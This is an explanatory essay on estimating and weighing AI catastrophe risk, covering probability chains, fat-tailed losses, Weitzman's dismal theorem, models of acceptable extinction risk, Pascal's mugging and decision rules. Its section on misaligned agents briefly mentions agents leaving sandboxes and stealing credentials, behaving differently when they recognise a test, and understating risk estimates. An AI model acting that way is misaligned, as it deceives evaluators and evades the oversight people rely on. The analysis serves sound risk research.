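The product is about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five numbers by 15 per cent of its value, such as from 40 to 46, would double the product. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent in 2022. Outside reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002 per cent (David Thorstad, a philosopher) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares, who leads an AI safety institute). The premises helped the reviewers identify what they disagreed about, but did not make their totals converge.

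Critics object that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave him a chance of about 2 per cent, but he won. The stages were not independent, because a candidate who survived the first few had shown strengths that would help with the rest. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

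Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is correct if he judged them well. But it is hard to estimate the fifth probability as if four alarming things had already happened. A chain of events also covers only one route to disaster. Three independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 14 per cent.

AI risk models face the same problem with dependence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI capabilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Yet most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling the links between parameters is laborious, since five parameters have ten possible pairs and ten have 45.

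Assuming that the stages of a scenario are independent can produce a large error. Suppose an AI system must get through six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 probability of passing each stage, or weak, with a 0.1 probability. Its overall probability of passing any one stage is 0.5, so an analyst who assumed independence would estimate a 1.6 per cent chance of passing all six. The true chance is about 27 per cent, because the system has an even chance of being strong, and a strong system passes all six 53 per cent of the time.

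### When the whole argument is wrong

Estimating every step correctly is no help if the argument that links them is flawed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their main case. Physicists had argued that the chance of the particle collider destroying the Earth was minute. Ord and his co-authors pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, while the public wants to know the probability of disaster overall:

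P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, but has a 10⁻³ chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10⁻². The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The overall risk is therefore about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

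Experts do make such errors. In 1954, the hydrogen bomb in the American test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction. Even a flawless calculation based on that assumption would have given the wrong result.

The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the safety argument is flawed. Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If this risk were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻², the total would be only two in a billion. The analyst has to estimate the risk in this case without using the argument, so the estimate is the kind of personal judgement the argument was meant to replace.

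The chance that an argument is flawed matters most for claims of very low risk. If a developer claims a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the reliability of its reasoning matters more than the figure. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent would change less. If his argument has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it were, the total rises only to 5.5 per cent. Errors can also make a risk look too high, but correcting for them has a limited effect. If an argument for a 50 per cent risk has a one-in-five chance of being flawed, the corrected estimate is still at least 40 per cent, even if the risk would be zero were the argument flawed.

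### A car bomb in Atlanta

The flaw in a risk model is often that it omits a scenario nobody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of these scenarios and quantify them. It divides catastrophes into three groups: those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second before anyone has observed it. This is meant to counter the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst past event as the worst that can happen.

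One example of turning an imagined scenario into an estimate of loss is an exercise that the US government's terrorism insurance programme set for insurers. In the scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 am on 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium. The instructions give the size of the bomb, the amount of caesium, and the wind, which carries the material about 10 kilometres towards the north-east. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack has happened in any city.

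Insurers can estimate the losses from an imagined attack without any record of similar ones because they know which buildings and employers they cover in the affected area. In the exercise, insurers were given what Kaplan and Garrick call the scenario *s* and asked to estimate the damage *x*, but not the probability *p* of the attack.

Carpenter and colleagues propose repeating this exercise indefinitely for AI, with an estimate of probability added. One team would write a detailed catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency would add these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publish the story and the revised total, and commission another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000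 passengers on the New York subway. A good story includes a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, such as an alert triggered by the terrorist's questions to the AI system, so that the exercise produces ideas for countermeasures as well as estimates of loss.

### What the estimator proves

The underlying model is a compound Poisson process, which insurers use for losses that arrive at random. In a period of length *t*, a random number N(t) of catastrophes occurs, each with its own random loss Z:

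total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ per year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. A disaster expected once in 50 years and costing $100 billion on average has an expected loss of 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues call their total the process-knowable risk estimate. It adds up λ × ξ for every observed and imagined type of catastrophe, using the underwriters' figures for the imagined ones, and includes nothing for the types that nobody has imagined. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who does not write scenarios and takes in each imagined risk only with some probability π. That analyst's estimate is lower, on average, by

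(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each imagined type. If π is one in four, the analyst misses $1.5 billion of the $2 billion above. They also prove that this analyst underestimates how widely losses vary, and that the advantage of writing scenarios is greatest in the early rounds.

These proofs compare two estimates but do not show that either is close to the true risk. Suppose the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year and the underwriters estimate $2 billion. An analyst who does not write scenarios estimates $0.5 billion, which is closer to the truth, but the formula counts the $1.5 billion difference from the underwriters' estimate as the analyst's error. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' estimates of damage, but they assume that the mistakes average out to zero, which nobody can check for an event that has never happened.

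Some of the model's other assumptions fit AI badly. It treats catastrophes as independent, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one successful attack may lead to more and that a failed power grid can bring down banks. The estimates cover only sudden jumps in loss, so they would miss a gradual loss of control. The model also requires a finite expected loss, which some fat-tailed distributions do not have. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have not imagined.

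### Do detailed stories feel too likely?

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less probable, because the detail has to be true as well, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman split 115 professional forecasters into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although their scenario was only one way the first group's could happen. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

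A vivid account of how AI destroys civilisation could have the same effect, and one with a timetable and named companies might be even more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues call such exaggerated estimates "hyperanxiety". They rely on separating writers from underwriters to correct the estimates, since underwriters with no stake in a story are free to give it a very low probability. However, their analysis assumes that underwriters become more sceptical as stories become more extreme. Separation may not be enough to ensure this, since Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had not written the stories they assessed either.

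People also underestimate possibilities that nobody has described to them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. For some participants, they removed several major branches, such as problems with the ignition. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share assigned to that category should have risen from about 8 to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14. Readers of an AI risk model will probably also underestimate a route to disaster that the model leaves out, even if it includes a category for everything else.

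Detailed stories can make the risks they describe look too large, while a lack of stories makes other risks look too small. One remedy is to use the details to estimate damage but leave them out when estimating frequency. To work out the loss from a radioactive bomb, an insurer needs details such as the street corner and the wind direction, but the probability of a bombing with exactly those details is practically zero. The insurer therefore needs the probability of a radioactive bomb in any large city, and several stories with different cities and winds to see how much the damage varies. For AI, an analyst could likewise estimate how often an agent escapes control for long enough to do serious damage, and use different stories to explore how much damage would follow.

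### From criminals to misaligned agents

SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Several parts of the method would not work for loss of control.

Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so an analyst can estimate the damage they would do without AI and then how much AI adds. Loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline, as Murray and colleagues note, so the analyst must estimate the whole risk instead of an increase in a known one. Loss of control also has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue, and Jackson and colleagues add that the lack of historical analogues makes it even harder to judge whether a set of scenarios is complete. The breaches of 2026 offer some material for the early stages, such as leaving a sandbox or stealing credentials, but none for an agent that responders cannot remove.

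The formula for annual loss is also harder to fill in for misalignment than for misuse. For misuse, the analyst counts criminal groups and their attempts. A misaligned system might run as thousands of copies that share information, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, and it is unclear whether to count them as one attacker or thousands. A misuse scenario assumes that the criminal intends harm, so a hacking test is at least relevant to what the criminal could achieve with AI's help. For a misaligned agent, the analyst also needs the probability that it will try to do harm, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

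Language models are a doubtful substitute for experts here. Jackson and colleagues warn that any use of AI systems to estimate the risks of AI may be circular. The main concern in a misuse study is that the estimates may be inaccurate, but when the question is whether AI systems can be trusted, a misaligned model might also have a reason to give a low estimate. Publishing scenarios carries a similar risk, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of them private. A misaligned system that knew what people were prepared for could choose something else.

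Other problems affect both kinds of risk. No one can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as flood modellers do with their forecasts. Researchers can test some parts of a model, for instance by running trials of how much AI helps novice hackers. A regulator needs an upper bound on the risk to be assured that a system is safe enough, but workshop participants suspected that many current estimates are lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of what could go wrong.

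Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, even if both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another. That shared result would help in choosing between safeguards against hacking, where the models can be based on a long record of real attacks. It would be weaker evidence for a misaligned agent, because the models could all include the same few imagined routes to harm and miss the same other route.

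## What happens to expected-value reasoning when the worst outcomes dominate?

Once analysts have a list of possible losses and their probabilities, they usually reduce it to one figure, the expected loss. This is the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability:

expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Expected-value reasoning multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. A government that cares only about averages should pay up to this total to remove the risk. The method works well when many moderate losses make up the total. For AI, a few extreme outcomes may account for nearly all of it, and analysts know least about how large and how likely those outcomes are.

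### How the tail sets the average

Deaths in wars and the energy of earthquakes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which huge events are rare but far less rare than a bell curve would suggest. If AI losses did the same, the chance that a loss *L* exceeds an amount *x* would be

P(L > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

Here *m* is the smallest loss the analyst counts, and *a* sets how fast larger losses become rare, so a lower *a* means a fatter tail. With *m* at $1 billion and *a* at 1, one loss in ten exceeds $10 billion and one in 100 exceeds $100 billion.

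If *a* is greater than 1, the average loss is am/(a − 1), which is $3 billion when *a* is 1.5 and $11 billion when it is 1.1. At 1.1, 93 per cent of losses are smaller than the average, and the largest 1 per cent account for about two-thirds of the total. When *a* is 1 or less, there is no finite average. With *a* at 1, losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $2.3 billion to the average, and each further tenfold range of losses adds the same amount, without end.

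Real losses have an upper limit because people have only so much to lose, so an analyst can rule out any loss above a chosen cap. The table values human extinction at either roughly $550 trillion, which is Apollo Research's figure, or $80 quadrillion, which comes from valuing each life at $10 million.

| *a* | Average with no cap | Cap of $550 trillion | Cap of $80 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
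| 1.5 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | $11 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion |
| 1 | Not finite | $13 billion | $18 billion |
| 0.5 | Not finite | $742 billion | $8.9 trillion |

The cap hardly affects the average when *a* is 1.5 but largely determines it when *a* is 0.5. If the analyst applied the cap by counting larger losses as exactly $550 trillion, instead of treating them as impossible, the $742 billion average would double to about $1.5 trillion.

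Even 20 past losses would not settle these choices. The usual estimate of *a* from n losses has a standard error of about a/√n, so with 20 losses and a true value of 1.1, the error is about 0.25, too large to tell whether the average is finite. No known loss of control over an AI system has cost even $1 billion. Two analysts who agree about every past incident could therefore estimate the average loss at $3 billion and $742 billion, with no way to prove either estimate wrong.

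### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that, under some assumptions, no amount of data stops the worst outcomes from dominating the expected value. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, implies that a society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to have a little more in a possible future disaster.

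The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. Economists use the coefficient of relative risk aversion, *η*, to measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. If *η* is 1, halving people's consumption doubles the value to them of an extra dollar. If *η* is 2, halving consumption quadruples that value, and cutting consumption to 1 per cent of its former level multiplies it by 10,000.

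Let *z* measure how far consumption collapses, leaving people with e⁻ᶻ of what they have now. An extra dollar is then worth e^(ηz) times as much as today. The analyst finds its expected value by multiplying e^(ηz) by the probability of each *z* and adding the results.

If *z* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the sum is finite. With a spread of 1 and *η* of 2, going from *z* = 10 to *z* = 11 makes the extra dollar about 7.4 times as valuable but the collapse about 36,000 times less likely, so worse disasters add less and less to the sum.

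In practice, the analyst has to infer the spread from a limited number of observations, which can never rule out that it is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a distribution with much fatter tails. With five observations, the step from 10 to 11 lowers the probability by only about 37 per cent, so the product of value and probability grows more than fourfold. The product keeps growing with every further step, so the sum is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number of them, the value, which grows exponentially, eventually rises faster than the probability falls.

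The theorem assumes that nothing limits how far consumption can fall, that risk aversion stays above zero however poor people become, and that the analyst starts without a firm upper limit on the spread. If *η* is greater than 1, utility (the measure of how well off people are) has no lower limit, so the expected loss of utility is also infinite.

Weitzman put a finite limit on what society should spend by adding a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, the figure governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing one death. His parameter represents how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation or the natural world. It works like the cap in the Pareto example, and the result depends heavily on it. Weitzman presumed it was very large, but nobody can observe it.

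He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 per cent and above 20°C at about 1 per cent. He based these estimates, which he called "wildly uncertain", on 22 published climate studies and a rough allowance for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and the seabed.

### Nordhaus, Pindyck and Weitzman's answer

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). He objected in particular to a utility function that makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society that followed it would spend any amount to remove even the smallest chance of that outcome, and no real society behaves like that.

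Robert Pindyck pointed out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinite result requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If an analyst caps that value, willingness to pay becomes finite, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck thought the chance of a merely very bad outcome could justify strict climate policy, even without fat tails.

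Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that he cared much more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics. He added that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate model, with risk aversion of 2. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, the model's reassuring results may also depend on an arbitrary choice of function. In Weitzman's example, if the harm from warming is subtracted from the benefits of consumption instead of reducing consumption by a percentage, the model's recommended emission cuts become much stricter, even with no uncertainty.

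The critics are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions and that we shouldn't use it to set a budget. But replacing it with a finite number requires a judgement about how bad the worst case is, and Weitzman argues that this judgement largely determines the result. He still held these basic ideas in a later exchange with both critics (Weitzman 2011).

That lesson applies even more strongly to AI because the evidence is weaker. Climate scientists can estimate how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and ice cores give them an 800,000-year record of greenhouse gas levels. Nobody has found a comparable quantity that links an AI system's capabilities to the damage it would do.

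The infinite result is less relevant to AI because it depends on people surviving with almost nothing, whereas extinction leaves nobody to consume anything. Economists usually give death a utility of zero, which makes extinction a very large but finite loss. The probability of extinction then matters more than the exact shape of the tail.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI also promises benefits on a scale that burning more coal does not, and the most capable systems may bring both the largest benefits and the gravest risks. The economist Charles Jones built simple models of this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Another year is worth the risk as long as

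growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at six for the United States today. Since 10 per cent is more than 1 per cent × 6, society should start using the AI. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption.

With risk aversion of 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start, because 2 per cent × 6 is more than 10 per cent.

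Risk aversion matters so much because utility has a ceiling when the risk-aversion coefficient is above 1. Past a certain point, more money hardly improves people's lives, so it cannot compensate for a substantial chance of losing them. In a second model, Jones calculated the highest one-off extinction risk worth taking. The model assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

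| What AI brings if people survive | Risk aversion of about 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The last row is high because longer lives add value beyond the limit on what extra consumption can add. Putting more weight on the future therefore has opposite effects, depending on whether AI extends life. In the infinite-consumption case with risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from about 30 to 91 per cent if they halve. Few people would accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction for longer lives. Jones notes that in his models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.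 Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who chooses for all of humanity between growth of 1.75 per cent a year with people in charge and an AI takeover that might cause immediate extinction. In the main example, growth after the takeover is 30 per cent a year if humanity survives. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and risk aversion of 1.5, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The limit is 45 per cent with risk aversion of 1, and about 0.001 per cent with risk aversion of 2.

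With risk aversion of 2, this planner is thousands of times more cautious than the society in Jones's model. Much of the difference comes from how well off people are at the start. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With risk aversion of 1.5, people then already have more than 99 per cent of the highest utility they could reach, so no amount of wealth could justify even a half per cent risk of extinction. If today's consumption were only 100 times that level, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6 per cent.

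Discounting can make certain extinction acceptable if it is far enough away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything more than 196 years from now has about 0.28 per cent of the total weight. The planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would therefore accept a takeover that was certain to end in extinction, as long as the extinction was at least 196 years away. If risk aversion were 1, a delay of 42 years would be enough. People who think that the lives of future generations matter as much as their own will see this as a reason to reject the discount rate.

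### How much should people spend on prevention?

Growiec and Prettner also ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk if AI development could not be stopped. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up roughly 70 per cent or more of consumption every year, forever, to cut the chance of immediate extinction from 10 per cent to zero. In the main example, with 30 per cent growth and 3 per cent discounting, the share is 87.5 per cent. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

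These shares are less extreme than they sound because the economy in the model grows fast. Giving up 87.5 per cent leaves people with an eighth of what they would have had, and growth of 30 per cent a year reverses that drop in about seven years. The planner in effect accepts a seven-year delay for safety, although the first few years would be very hard.

The calculation also assumes that the money removes the whole risk. It therefore gives the most that safety could be worth rather than a sensible budget, since nobody knows how to guarantee safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) comes closer to a budget by including how effectively spending reduces the risk.

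The usual US figure for the value of a life is $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent extinction risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones sets risk aversion at 2, discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

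The result is sensitive to these guesses. Counting a future population as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5 per cent of GDP. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the share falls to 8.3 per cent, and if it is 0.1 per cent, the best policy is to spend nothing. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending buys about $3 worth of safety in the main case but only 30 cents' worth when the risk is a tenth as large. He also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The average share was 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

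No data support the effectiveness figures, and a government that doubled its safety budget might not be able to tell whether the risk had fallen. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number. His model is better evidence that if the risk is around 1 per cent and spending can reduce it, governments should spend far more than they do, even if they care only about people alive today.

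Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter on how much governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, reach a similar conclusion using standard cost-benefit analysis. They contrast their approach with a common argument from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. That argument implies that people today should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from them. Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could base its policy on that argument.

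### Pascal's mugging

The longtermist argument can demand so much because there might be an enormous number of future people. With stakes that large, even a tiny probability can outweigh every ordinary concern. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it would give up any certain good, however great, for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 as "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save 10³⁰ lives in return. You think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that this is true, so handing over the wallet saves ten billion lives in expectation. If you object that such a large promise is less believable, the stranger can name a larger number.

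The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability we assign to someone's being able to decide the fate of many people should fall in proportion to the number of lives at stake, because very few people can ever be in that position. This stops the expected value from growing with the number of lives. But it would also require people to dismiss very strong evidence that they were in such a position.

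Another solution is to put a ceiling on utility, as economists do for consumption when they set risk aversion above 1. Beyond some point, the mugger's larger promises then add almost no value. But people with such values become extremely timid near the ceiling. Suppose the value of saving *N* lives is 1 − e^(−N/10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Saving 100 billion people then has a value of 0.99995, and someone with these values would rather save them for certain than take a 99.99 per cent chance of saving ten trillion. The ceiling is also as arbitrary as the cap on losses.

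People could instead treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. This resolves the mugger case and matches how people treat many everyday risks. However, any risk can fall below the threshold if an analyst divides it finely enough. A one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe might consist of a thousand scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Small risks from separate decisions also add up. If developers released 10,000 models, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, no single release would exceed a threshold of one in a million, but the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent.

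Some philosophers accept fanaticism because a series of reasonable trades leads to it. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers to multiply the number of lives by a thousand if you let your chance of success fall by 1 per cent of its current value. Most people would accept. After 2,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. If every trade is an improvement, and improvements add up, the final gamble must be better than the certain rescue. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that anyone who wants to avoid both fanaticism and timidity must deny that improvements add up in this way.

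In practice, accepting the conclusion would let the most speculative possibilities dominate public policy, and whoever described the largest stakes would control the budget. Infinite stakes are a worse problem, because if every action has some tiny chance of an infinitely good result, every action has the same infinite expected value, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

### Is AI catastrophe a Pascalian risk?

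Many surveyed researchers believe the risk of AI catastrophe is several per cent. If they are right, the critics who sometimes dismiss it as a Pascal's mugging are wrong, because the expected loss is enormous without assuming tiny probabilities or counting future generations. A 5 per cent chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of 400 million lives. People buy fire insurance and wear seat belts against much smaller risks.

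A single project may have only a tiny chance of preventing the disaster, but this doesn't make it Pascalian either. If a $1 billion research programme lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation at $125,000 each, a bargain by the standards of US safety rules. Voters and vaccine researchers also act on small chances of making a difference. The argument is weakest in its evidence for the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody can measure so small a change in a risk that experts disagree about so widely.

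If the risk is far lower, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much less spending. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion for the whole country. Removing a one-in-a-billion risk is worth one cent each, or $3.4 million in total, which would pay for a small research team.

Only the lives of future generations could justify heavy spending on a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁶ of them, and the expected loss would be ten million lives. A government's budget would then depend on whether it accepted fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous losses dominate its decisions), capped utility or ignored tiny probabilities.

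But a sceptic would need very strong evidence to claim a risk as low as one in a billion. The chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong is probably much greater than that, as with arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The more practical disagreement is over whether the risk is nearer 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Present evidence cannot settle this, yet in Jones's model the higher figure justifies heavy spending and the lower figure justifies none.

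## Which decision rules work when probabilities are missing?

Using a decision rule that needs no probabilities is one way to avoid such disputes. Decision theorists have worked on these rules since around 1950. To apply one, a person needs only a list of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a payoff for each combination of option and state.

Suppose a developer must decide whether to proceed with a new AI system, proceed with costly safeguards, or halt. The payoffs below are invented and could stand for billions of dollars of benefit to society.

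| Option | System is benign | System escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | −300 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 800 | −100 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

### Maximin, regret and Hurwicz's rule

Under the maximin rule, a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −300, −100 and 0, so the developer halts. It would still halt if the safeguards cut the loss from an escape to 1, giving up a possible gain of 800 to avoid a possible loss of 1. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, decisions made this way are often too conservative.

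Maximin has an advantage when nobody can estimate the damage, because it requires only a ranking of outcomes. A developer who follows it halts whether an escape would do 100 units of damage or 100 million.

Minimax regret is less cautious. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the rule to Abraham Wald (1950) and Leonard Savage (1951). An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's payoff. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance, across all states, from the best choice. A person using the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

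| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if it escapes | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Halt | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The developer now chooses safeguards, but this result depends on the size of the loss. If an escape caused a loss of more than 1,000 even with safeguards, halting would have the smallest maximum regret. So the developer needs to know at least whether the loss would exceed 1,000, and for a misaligned agent it has no way to find out.

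Minimax regret is also flawed because adding an option the developer would never choose can change its decision. Suppose someone adds a reckless option with a payoff of 1,200 if the system is benign and −900 if it escapes. The best payoff in the benign state rises to 1,200, which raises the maximum regret of the safeguards to 400, while the maximum regret of proceeding stays at 300. The developer therefore switches from safeguards to proceeding. A lobbyist who understood this could change the decision by proposing such an option.

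The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. A person gives a weight *w* to the worst outcome of each option and 1 − *w* to the best. The scores are:

- proceed: 1,000 − 1,300*w*
- safeguards: 800 − 900*w*
- halt: 0

The developer proceeds if *w* is below 0.5, uses safeguards if it is between 0.5 and about 0.89, and halts if it is higher. The weight expresses pessimism, but in this table the calculation is the same as an expected value calculation with *w* as the probability of escape. A critic could fairly say that the developer has chosen a probability and given it another name. The two calculations differ when the options have their worst outcomes in different states.

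### Catastrophe on both sides

Halting looks safe in the table because none of its listed outcomes is bad. But the table omits a state in which the system would escape and a less careful rival would build it anyway if the developer halted.

| Option | Benign | Escapes control | Escapes, and a rival builds it after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,000 | −300 | −300 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 800 | −100 | −100 |
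| Halt | 0 | 0 | −400 |

The worst outcomes are now −300, −100 and −400, so the developer chooses safeguards under maximin. Minimax regret still leads to the same choice. Under Hurwicz's rule, no weight leads to a halt, because safeguards have a better best outcome and a better worst outcome than halting.

This is a mild case of a standard objection to worst-case reasoning. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, points out that research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. Telling a regulator to avoid the worst case then doesn't help them decide whether to allow the technology. In the table, the developer can still choose because the three worst outcomes differ in size. The rule gives no answer when every option could lead to the same worst outcome. Phillips-Robins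 thinks this is the usual situation, since no available policy rules out a pandemic.

One reply is that extinction is a special case. People die when a cure is delayed, but it can still be developed later, while nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consequences of deciding wrongly, either way, on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposed treaty to ban superintelligence. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If a nation wrongly halts development, it loses economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind nations that continued.

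Replacing every loss from an escape with −1,000,000 tests the reply. Without a rival, both maximin and minimax regret recommend a halt, so extinction does decide the choice. With a rival, everyone might die even after a halt, so maximin gives a three-way tie.

Minimax regret does little better. Halting might prevent extinction in one state, but in another it might let a rival build a lethal system when the developer's own safeguards would have worked. Halting and using safeguards would then each have a maximum regret of about a million points, so a difference of a few hundred would decide between them, even though the developer needs to know which mistake is more likely.

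The special status of extinction therefore supports halting only if a halt makes extinction less likely, which depends on what rivals do. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty for this reason, and under their draft the parties would help prevent development in countries that have not joined. The table assumes that the rival's behavior does not depend on the developer's choice, but a rival can respond. Root's game-theory study for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. If a rival would stop when the developer does, the third column no longer applies.

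### Using a range of probabilities

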